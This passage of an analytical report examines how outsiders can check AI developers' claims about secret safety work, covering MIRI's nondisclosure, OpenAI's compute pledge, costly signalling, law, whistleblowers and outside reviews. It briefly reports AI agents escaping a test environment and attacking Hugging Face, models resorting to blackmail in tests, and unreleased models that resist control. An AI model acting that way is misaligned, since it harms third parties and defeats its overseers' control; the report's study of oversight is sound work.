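- Employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing but not dangerous ideas. Larks offered this only as a hope, and it wouldn't help if the research was honest but going nowhere, since there would be no wrongdoing to leak.

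Larks had donated to MIRI for many years but decided not to in 2018, mainly because of the lack of disclosure and partly because of MIRI's large budget and reserves.

One commenter on a later review argued that secrecy had changed less than it seemed to, because few outsiders had checked MIRI's work when it was public. The commenter supported MIRI because they found its leaders' published reasoning about AI risk convincing. They also argued that MIRI hadn't invented its caution as an excuse when it ran out of results, since it had once spent almost six months deciding whether to publish an important one. That is a fair defence of MIRI's motives, but donors still couldn't tell whether the secret research was working. Other participants in the discussion recalled that publication had mattered to at least one large funder, Open Philanthropy, which had thought poorly of MIRI's research until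 it read that same result.

### What MIRI said about its results

In its review of 2018, MIRI reported "steady and significant" progress on the new research, though slower than it would have liked. Outsiders could check its optimism only against the work it published. Scott Garrabrant, who led some of MIRI's longer-running research, had predicted how much progress it would publish in five areas. The published work fell short of his prediction in three and matched it in two. But MIRI warned that these results were a poor guide to its overall progress, because it had kept more of the work private than Garrabrant expected. It also declined to make new predictions for 2019, which removed one of the few tests available to outsiders.

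In December 2020, however, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI had spent about $17 million on all its activities, public and private, over the previous three years.

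This admission is easier to believe than the earlier optimism because it went against MIRI's interests. Nothing in it suggests that MIRI had misled anyone about its purpose. Of the explanations Larks listed, a lack of publishable results seems closest to the truth, although MIRI adopted its policy while it still expected to succeed. But donors waited two years for the news, and they had to rely on MIRI's own judgement that the work had failed, as they had when it reported progress.

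MIRI doesn't seem to have lost its main funder because of its secrecy. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.4 million in 2018 and $4.38 million in 2020. Some donors were evidently willing to fund research that most people couldn't see, and they were probably right about its purpose, although that didn't make the research successful.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI gave a more specific assurance in July 2023, when it announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It hoped to solve this problem within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

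The team published some of its research, but OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power the team received. In May 2024 both leaders resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research efforts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

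A few days later Fortune (2024) reported that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team had never received close to the 20 per cent of computing power it was promised, and OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment. A later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

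Fortune's sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Leike said under his own name. Together, the two accounts are good evidence that the team didn't get a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording was so open to interpretation.

The South China Morning Post, for example, left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, so readers could easily think it covered all the computing power OpenAI would acquire over the four years. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed the pledge in different words. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported it as at least 20 per cent of the company's computing resources for safety measures. Suppose the invented developer made each version of the promise when it had 100,000 chips, then grew to 500,000 over four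 years.

| Version | What the developer promises | Chips owed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A fifth of what it already has, for aligning superintelligent AI | 20,000, or 4% of the new total |
| South China Morning Post, on the broader reading | A fifth of everything it has by the end, for the same problem | 100,000 |
| Altman's restatement, as reported by The Decoder | At least a fifth of its computing resources, for safety in general | At least 100,000, though for a much wider range of work |

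The promise also left the timing loose. Under the original wording, the developer would owe the equivalent of 20,000 chips running for four years. If it provided only 2,000 in the first year, it could still keep its promise by providing 26,000 in each of the next three. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after ten months. At that point, a company could have supplied almost nothing and still said it would catch up.

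OpenAI also did not promise all the computing power to one team. It called the Superalignment team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could count their work towards the promise too. The restatement covers even more, since "safety measures" could include using RLHF to make a commercial chatbot better behaved.

Including a number in the original promise made it only slightly easier to check. An outsider would also have needed to know OpenAI's total computing power in July 2023, how much each team used and which work counted. OpenAI published none of this. The people who knew the figures were employees, and until May 2024 OpenAI had clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed it to revoke stock options it had already granted. It has since promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

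### Safety research that companies don't publish

AI companies keep much more safety research internal without making any public promise about it. In 2025 a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, collected published accounts and asked current and former employees of leading developers what their companies held back. The participant became confident that these companies kept some safety research internal, but was much less sure why. The participant also warned that the evidence was not thorough or fully balanced, and that parts of the argument were speculative.

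Most of the evidence about OpenAI came from former employees. One of them, Calvin French-Owen, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher told the author that getting approval to publish had become harder, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish.

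The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing, and that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models.

The accounts of Anthropic were the most favourable. One staff member said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Another later said that researchers were generally very free to publish but had to consider the time it took. Both apparently worked at Anthropic when they spoke, whereas the critics of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had left, which may explain some of the difference between the accounts.

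Most unpublished work probably has a mundane explanation. Writing a paper can take weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too minor to be worth writing up. The author thought these reasons explained most of the gap, and set aside research on getting past safeguards, which can be dangerous to publish. All three companies have also published major safety research. Learning only that a company has unpublished safety research should therefore barely change an outsider's opinion of the company.

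The more worrying possibility is that a company withholds useful safety research for commercial reasons, which the author called "safety hoarding". Business customers want reliable models, so a method that stops a model from misbehaving can be worth more to a company if its competitors don't have it. Even if every experiment behind the method were real safety work, the company would still be using the result to gain an advantage. Its competitors' models would go without the protection, and other researchers might spend months rediscovering the method.

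Companies may also withhold embarrassing results. One commenter thought the press had punished Anthropic for publishing tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, while companies that published no such research escaped criticism. If a company responds by holding back bad news, its published papers will be misleading as a group even if each one is accurate. Suppose the invented closed team has 10 reassuring results and 10 alarming ones, and publishes 9 of the reassuring ones and 3 of the alarming ones. Three-quarters of its published results will be reassuring, compared with half of all its results.

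### A company with one product

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and said that having no other products would protect the company's work from short-term commercial pressure. In September, Reuters reported that SSI had raised $1 billion and had about ten employees. By April 2025 it had raised another $2 billion, and the *Financial Times* reported that investors valued it at $32 billion.

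SSI's declared purpose includes capabilities research as well as safety. Its founders said they planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Having no other products does remove one temptation, which is to divert chips to something like a chatbot. But SSI's investors presumably expect a return on their $3 billion, and the only thing it plans to sell is superintelligence.

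SSI's later disclosures were mostly about its staff and plans. Sutskever became chief executive in July 2025 after Gross left. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might drop its plan to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first. He thought the work might take longer than expected and saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI. He also said he had ideas about how models could learn as reliably as people do, but that people in the field could no longer discuss the subject freely.

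The change of plan may well be sensible, but it shows that even a company with a single aim can quickly reconsider how to pursue it. Outsiders cannot judge from these disclosures whether safety has stayed ahead of capabilities. They would need to know how SSI measures each and what its research has found.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also present withholding a model as a safety measure. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive work instead of releasing it to the public. It argued that the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that defenders needed time to fix them before attackers got similar tools.

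Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that Anthropic hadn't compared the model with existing automated security tools or given its false-positive rate, meaning how often it raises false alarms. If, for example, a model reports 1,000 weaknesses and only 100 are real, engineers have to work through 900 false alarms, and an older tool might have found the same 100. Khlaaf argued that the restriction supported Anthropic's "safety first" image and made it harder for independent experts to check its claims. Another specialist, Henry Ajder, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and thought the claims were substantial.

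Both could be right. The restriction costs Anthropic sales, which makes it better evidence of concern than words alone, but calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is.

Despite the restriction, partners could check whether the weaknesses reported in their own software were real, and they had strong reason to do so. But each partner would know most about its own software, and some had business ties to Anthropic (Google, for example, is an investor). Khlaaf's objection is strongest for claims that could be checked without access to the model. Anthropic could publish a false-positive rate or a comparison with older tools without helping attackers much, so the danger of releasing the model would not justify withholding those figures.

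### Why the claims about intentions survived

Nobody has shown that any of these organisations was only pretending to care about safety. But this is weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere organisation would rarely leave proof. Suppose an outsider is 70 per cent confident that an organisation is sincere, and that the public would have a 95 per cent chance of finding no proof if it were insincere. Finding none should then raise the outsider's confidence only to 71 per cent.

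Claims about resources and results were easier to get wrong, and insiders could tell when they were. Leike's team knew it was short of chips, and Soares knew that the research had stalled. Outsiders learned about both problems because insiders disclosed them, but still can't judge SSI's private work or most of what the larger companies leave unpublished.

A promise about resources can also fail even if everyone meant it. In July 2023 OpenAI's leaders may have intended to give alignment a fifth of their computing power, then found each month that a product needed the chips more urgently. In 2026 Anthropic, too, weakened its pledge to pause development, after it came to fear falling behind its competitors. A donor or legislator who correctly judged the leaders sincere when they made these promises would still have been wrong to count on them.

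## What would make a false assurance costly to the developer?

A developer can announce that its programme serves only safety whether or not this is true, so outsiders learn very little from the announcement. They learn more from a costly signal, an act that is easier for an honest party to carry out than for a dishonest one. Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his main example.

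Suppose employers can't tell which applicants are productive. A productive worker is worth 2 to them and an unproductive one 1. A unit of education costs the unproductive worker 1 in effort and money, and the productive worker 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The productive worker gets the education and ends up with 1.25, more than the 1 they would get without it. The unproductive worker would end up with only 0.5, so they don't get it. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the education taught neither of them anything useful.

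An assurance is credible when it is harder for a dishonest developer to give than for an honest one. A $100 million gift to university safety research doesn't meet this condition, because it costs the same whether or not the developer is diverting chips. Publishing a monthly list of everyone who used the closed team's model would take an honest developer some clerical work, but a developer that was diverting chips would have to stop doing so or forge the list.

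### Paying now and paying later

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that a government can use to convince a rival it would fight. It can sink costs by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making a public threat, which costs nothing at the time but will embarrass its leaders if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though the difficulty of backing down makes war more likely.

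Tying hands seems well suited to an honest developer because it pays only if it breaks its word. For example, the hypothetical developer could promise a large payment to charity if anyone diverts the closed team's chips. This penalty is less reliable than the one Fearon describes, because his audience can see whether a leader backs down, while the public may never learn of a diversion.

The payment a developer owes for a false assurance has to be large enough to make up for the low chance of discovery. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, using 500 chips for a year is worth about $8.8 million. A payment of just over $8.8 million would deter a developer that is certain to get caught. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the payment has to exceed $88 million, and if it is one in a hundred, $880 million.

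*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI. It adds instalment costs, which the signaller incurs over time, and reducible costs, which the signaller incurs at the start but may recover later. The report is not specifically about exclusivity claims, so each of its examples needs a further test.

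| CSET's example | When the cost falls | Would a diverting developer do it too? |
|---|---|---|
| A public commitment to test models | Later, if the developer breaks it | Yes, since it can test its models thoroughly and still divert chips |
| Large testing facilities | At the start | Probably, because products need testing too |
| Accounting for the use of chips in data centres | Over time | Less readily, because it would have to stop the diversion, hide it or falsify the accounts |
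| Models that people can interpret more easily | At the start, though the developer may recover it | Probably, because such models are easier to fix and to sell |

The report also praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a comparable product. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, which is decent evidence that it didn't want to start a race. But the delay is poor evidence that a secret safety programme serves only safety, because a developer can keep a model off the market and still use it internally for any purpose.

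A more recent delay has a similar weakness as evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Delays are expensive, but better security also stops competitors from stealing the model, so a developer diverting its safety programme to other purposes might well do the same.

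### What a company can borrow from presidents

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American legal scholars, considered a similar problem in *The Credible Executive* (2007). A president may need secrecy and wide discretion for good reasons, but voters can't distinguish a well-meaning president from one who would abuse these powers. If voters trust neither, everyone is worse off when the president is well-meaning. Posner and Vermeule looked for things a well-meaning president could do that an ill-meaning one would lose too much by doing.

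One way to make a false assurance riskier is to appoint opponents. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, put Republicans in charge of the War and Navy departments. Such appointments are riskier for a president with something to hide, because an opponent has less reason than an ally to keep quiet about it. An AI developer could give a well-known critic a senior post in its closed programme, with access to the job logs. But the developer chooses the critic, decides what they see and can dismiss them. It may also pay them partly in shares, which gives them a stake in the company's success.

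Another option is to split authority, for example by handing a decision to an independent commission. The invented company could put someone outside the closed team's chain of command in control of the team's chips, and require a board committee to approve every other use of the team's model. This makes diversion harder because more people have to agree to it, but it fails if the same person can replace them all.

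OpenAI's board showed how fragile such a check can be. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, the chief executive. He was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had voted against him, including Toner, lost their seats. *The New York Times* reported that Altman had earlier complained to her about *Decoding Intentions*, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

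A president can also accept binding rules, such as strict liability, which means paying for abuses whether or not anyone intended them. Strict liability suits the claim that a programme serves only safety well, since diversion to other uses often happens without a decision by the people at the top. A developer could sign a contract with an outside body and owe it money for any undeclared use of the programme. An internal policy is much weaker, because the developer can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

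### When a reputation is worth spending

Even without a contract, a developer that lies may lose the trust it needs later. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a decision-maker who repeatedly relies on an informed adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. A friend tells the truth, and an enemy may do the same while little is at stake, so that the decision-maker will believe a lie when it matters more. Once the decision-maker catches the lie, the enemy has no credibility left.

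A simple calculation shows when honesty pays. Let *v* be the yearly value of being trusted, δ the weight a developer gives to next year compared with this year, and *d* the chance that a lie comes out. If exposure would destroy all trust from next year on, lying pays when its gain is greater than

*d* × δ*v* / (1 − δ)

Suppose trust is worth $100 million a year to the developer and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Trust in all future years is then worth $900 million today. The developer would have to gain more than $900 million from a lie that is certain to be exposed for it to be worthwhile, but only more than $90 million if the chance of exposure is one in ten.

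Now suppose the developer expects AI to transform its business within a few years, after which it will hardly need the public's trust. If δ falls to 0.5, future trust is worth only $100 million, and at the same chance of exposure, any lie that gains more than $10 million is profitable. Diverting 500 chips for a year, worth $8.8 million, would fall just below that threshold. But if the diversion helped the developer reach a major breakthrough before its competitors, the gain could be worth more than all the trust it would lose.

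A record of honesty is weaker evidence than it seems. A developer that has told the truth about its headcount for five years may be honest, or it may not yet have had a good enough reason to lie. Its record is more informative if it includes occasions when telling the truth harmed its interests.

### A changed pledge and an unenforceable accord

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, one of the best-known voluntary commitments in AI. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

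Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that it was hard to tell when a model had become dangerous, that governments were making slow progress, and that no company could easily achieve some safeguards alone. It promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports in place of the old pledge.

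These reasons may be sound, but they also show why the pledge was weak evidence from the start. It required no sacrifice from Anthropic until a pause became necessary, so a developer with no intention of pausing could have made the same promise. Anthropic could also release itself from the pledge by publishing a new version. The pressure to do so was bound to be greatest when competitors were close behind, which was also when Anthropic had the most to lose by pausing.

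Still, the pledge was specific enough that outsiders noticed when it changed. If Anthropic had promised only to "take safety seriously", it could have made the same decision without changing the pledge. Anthropic made the change publicly, so it broke a commitment rather than making a false statement. It presumably lost some trust, but it still sold shares to the public later that year.

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

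All six signed the same accord, so a signature can't help anyone tell an honest signatory from one that diverts its safety programme to other uses. Signing may still have affected what they did. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators and said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. But before he signed, Altman had already promised to let evaluators in, so it is hard to tell how much the accord added.

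### What the law punishes

Laws can give a developer more to lose from a false assurance than an accord can. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It covers catastrophes that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

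This law only partly covers the exclusivity claim. If the invented developer said its closed team used 10,000 chips to prevent catastrophes, but half of them were being used for a product, the state might have a case. If only 500 were, the developer could argue that the difference was immaterial, that it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, or that the chief executive didn't know about it.

SB 53 also lets a developer redact the documents it has to publish if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This partly addresses the problem that a company can delete its secrets, but only for documents the law requires, which may not include the closed team's job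 logs.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, lets the state's attorney general sue large developers for false statements or for failing to make required reports. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models, and ask for access to the models, including source code. It can fine providers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

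The fines differ widely. Suppose the invented developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion and must decide whether to lie about its $8.8 million diversion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of getting caught at which the fine outweighs the gain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None, for a single violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | None, for a single violation |
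| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (here, $600 million) | About 1.5% |

The European fine is the only one large enough to deter this lie by itself, but it covers misleading answers to the Commission and not misleading public announcements. The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. It is debatable whether that exclusion covers a model that a company uses only internally, and a developer with a secret programme would have strong reason to argue that it does.

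Penalties for false statements also encourage vague ones. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as writing that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". American courts often treat such language as promotion because nobody could prove it false. A lawyer would probably advise the hypothetical developer to replace "only safety" with "committed to safety". Listeners should notice if a developer refuses to repeat a specific claim in a document where false statements are penalised.

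### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 may show what consequences a developer can face for a general assurance about its internal work. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

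OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson said that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. The state's figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI, but these were not 80 confirmed attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out.

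The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are older and much broader than SB 53. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people who received a misleading statement. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged misconduct and for court orders changing how OpenAI works, which could cost far more.

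Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow (2026) that the suit's discovery process, in which each side must hand over evidence, might also produce a fuller account of what happened (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Myrow noted that this depends on the parties not settling first. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, which at least makes deleting them riskier.

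The state seems to have had difficulty getting those facts without a lawsuit. It had served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint says that OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. If even a state with subpoena powers has trouble finding out what a developer did, the chance of discovery in these calculations may be quite low.

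### Will insiders speak?

Employees can make a false assurance much more likely to be exposed, since some of them would have to carry out any diversion of the programme to other purposes. But they may have a lot to lose by talking. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" the public. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024).

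They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that staff should try this route before going public, once it existed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and that loose disclosure could help malicious actors.

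SB 53 addresses part of the complaint. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

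In the invented programme, a safety researcher on the closed team would probably qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection, but the product engineer who receives the diverted chips probably wouldn't. Even the researcher might not be protected for reporting the diversion of 500 chips, because it may be neither illegal nor a catastrophic danger. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who reports it to a newspaper.

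A dispute at OpenAI shows that it can be hard to judge what happens to staff who deal with outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It was investigating a leak about its model design and suspected them of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to reporters.

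OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

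The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they received no written explanation. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation investigating the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had first removed company secrets from it. Wang was told she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and had reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

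Outsiders can't tell from what either side has published why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. A company protecting real secrets and a company getting rid of critics could both dismiss people, cite a breach of trust and decline to elaborate. The researchers might also sincerely but wrongly believe they were punished for their views. All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. While he worked there, that freedom was a decent signal of OpenAI's good faith.

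Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, they may deter other staff from talking to outsiders. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening. Both have an obvious interest in the dispute, but the fear is plausible, because staff who don't know which outside contact got a colleague dismissed have good reason to avoid all outside contact.

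### When insiders' silence is evidence

Insiders also can't report what they don't know. Secret work is often compartmented, so each person learns only what their own task requires. A researcher on the invented team knows which experiments they ran, and the person who allocates chips knows how many went to each project. Neither necessarily knows whether a manager has passed a result to the product team. All 50 people could truthfully say they had done only safety work, even if the programme as a whole had served another purpose.

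Of 50 silent employees, only four may be in a position to know of a diversion, so only their silence is evidence against one. Suppose each person who knows of a diversion has the same chance of exposing it and decides independently, and nobody makes false accusations. The chance that everyone stays silent is then (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is each person's chance of speaking and *k* is the number who know. If nobody speaks, an outsider who was 70 per cent confident that the programme served only safety should update as follows.

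| People who would know | Chance that each would speak | Chance that a diversion stays secret | Confidence after hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 8% | 97% |
| 50 | 1% | 61% | 79% |
| 4 | 5% | 81% | 74% |
| 4 | 1% | 96% | 71% |

Silence is strong evidence only in the top row, where many people know and each is reasonably likely to talk. In the bottom row, it is no better evidence than the developer's own assurance. Even the top row overstates the strength of the evidence if staff don't decide independently, because one dismissal or one strict confidentiality agreement can silence them all.

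How likely someone is to speak out also depends on what they would have to reveal. Wang, who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, guessed that its nearly 1,400 signatories were about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading laboratories. But signing didn't require them to reveal confidential facts, so the share who would disclose a diversion is probably much lower.

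Some insiders still talk to reporters. In November 2026, weeks after the dismissals, Mills reported that more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI had described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees told her they feared executives would put profits before safety. She did not name her sources, and some worked outside the two companies, so readers can't tell how many had seen the tests themselves. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with part of their concern, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

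The sources' accounts are a good reason to doubt any suggestion that unreleased models are safely under control. They provide hardly any evidence about whether safety teams' chips or results go to other work, since the article wasn't about that. The sources didn't mention any such diversion, but that is little reassurance, because they may not have known about it and, as far as the article shows, nobody had asked them.

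## What can an outside reviewer with access establish?

Most employees wouldn't know about a diversion, and those who did might be afraid to report it. The developer could instead bring in an outside reviewer, an independent person or body that gets access the public doesn't have and reports on what it finds.

The public still can't inspect the programme and has to trust somebody, but that can be the reviewer rather than the developer. It is easier to judge whether to believe a reviewer, and to find out what it saw, because the reviewer can publish, without revealing any research, who chose it, who paid it, which records it read, which staff it questioned and who could edit its report.

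### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a reviewer examines the invented programme and reports no diversion. As before, an outsider starts 70 per cent confident that the programme serves only safety. Suppose also that 95 per cent of honest developers would pass the review, and the rest would fail because of bad records or the reviewer's mistakes. The value of a clean report depends on how often a developer that was diverting its programme would also pass.

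| Diverting developers that would pass | Confidence after a clean report | Confidence after a report of diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | 54% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 10% | 96% | 11% |
| 2% | 99% | 11% |

A review that 90 per cent of diverting developers would pass is no better evidence than the developer's own assurance. If 60 per cent would pass, then in a group of 700 honest and 300 diverting developers, 665 honest ones and 180 diverting ones get clean reports, so 79 per cent of the clean reports are right. If only 10 per cent would pass, 96 per cent of the clean reports are right. The legislature had to be more than 90 per cent confident before it exempted the team's chips from a reporting rule, so it could rely on a clean report only if fewer than about a quarter of diverting developers would pass.

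All of this assumes that the reviewer reports what it finds. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the reviewer would write a clean report whatever it found. If only 10 per cent of programmes that do not serve only safety would otherwise pass the review, a clean report then raises confidence to 89 per cent, just short of what the legislature needs, instead of 96.

### Five experts and a secret cipher

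In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced an encryption chip for telephones and similar devices. The chip scrambled messages with a method called Skipjack, but law enforcement officials with legal authority could recover the key and read them. The NSA had designed Skipjack and classified it, so customers couldn't check whether it was strong or whether the NSA had hidden a weakness (a trapdoor) in it.

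The President offered outside experts the confidential details of Skipjack, an encryption method, and asked them to report publicly. Officials invited 11 people, and six declined. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes the other five's work. Skipjack's designer gave them a complete description of the method and the reason for each feature. The reviewers met for three days in June and three in July, and worked separately in between. Denning ran statistical tests at the NSA, where staff helped with the programming. The group also looked for known types of weakness, such as keys that make a message easier to decode.

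The reviewers found no significant risk that anyone would break the Skipjack cipher by trying every possible key in the next 30 to 40 years, or that anyone could break it by a shortcut. They also concluded that its strength did not depend on keeping it secret. The government had other reasons for secrecy, such as stopping people from building compatible devices without law enforcement access. The reviewers' conclusion was useful to outsiders because it meant the secrecy wasn't hiding a weak cipher, and only someone who had seen the cipher could say that with any authority.

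The reviewers acknowledged how much they relied on the NSA. A full evaluation would have taken many years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack, and ran some tests of their own.

The reviewers seem to have been right. The government published Skipjack in June 1998, and Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, reported on their first week of trying to break it. Their main result was an attack on a variant with three operations removed. Three of them later found an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds, but it was only slightly faster than trying every key. No one has published a practical attack on the full cipher, although its safety margin was smaller than "no significant risk" might suggest.

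But Skipjack was only one component of the chip, and the reviewers left the rest of the system to a later report. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the chip's law enforcement access mechanism without breaking Skipjack. What the favourable report said about the cipher still held, but anyone who had read it as an endorsement of the whole chip would have been wrong.

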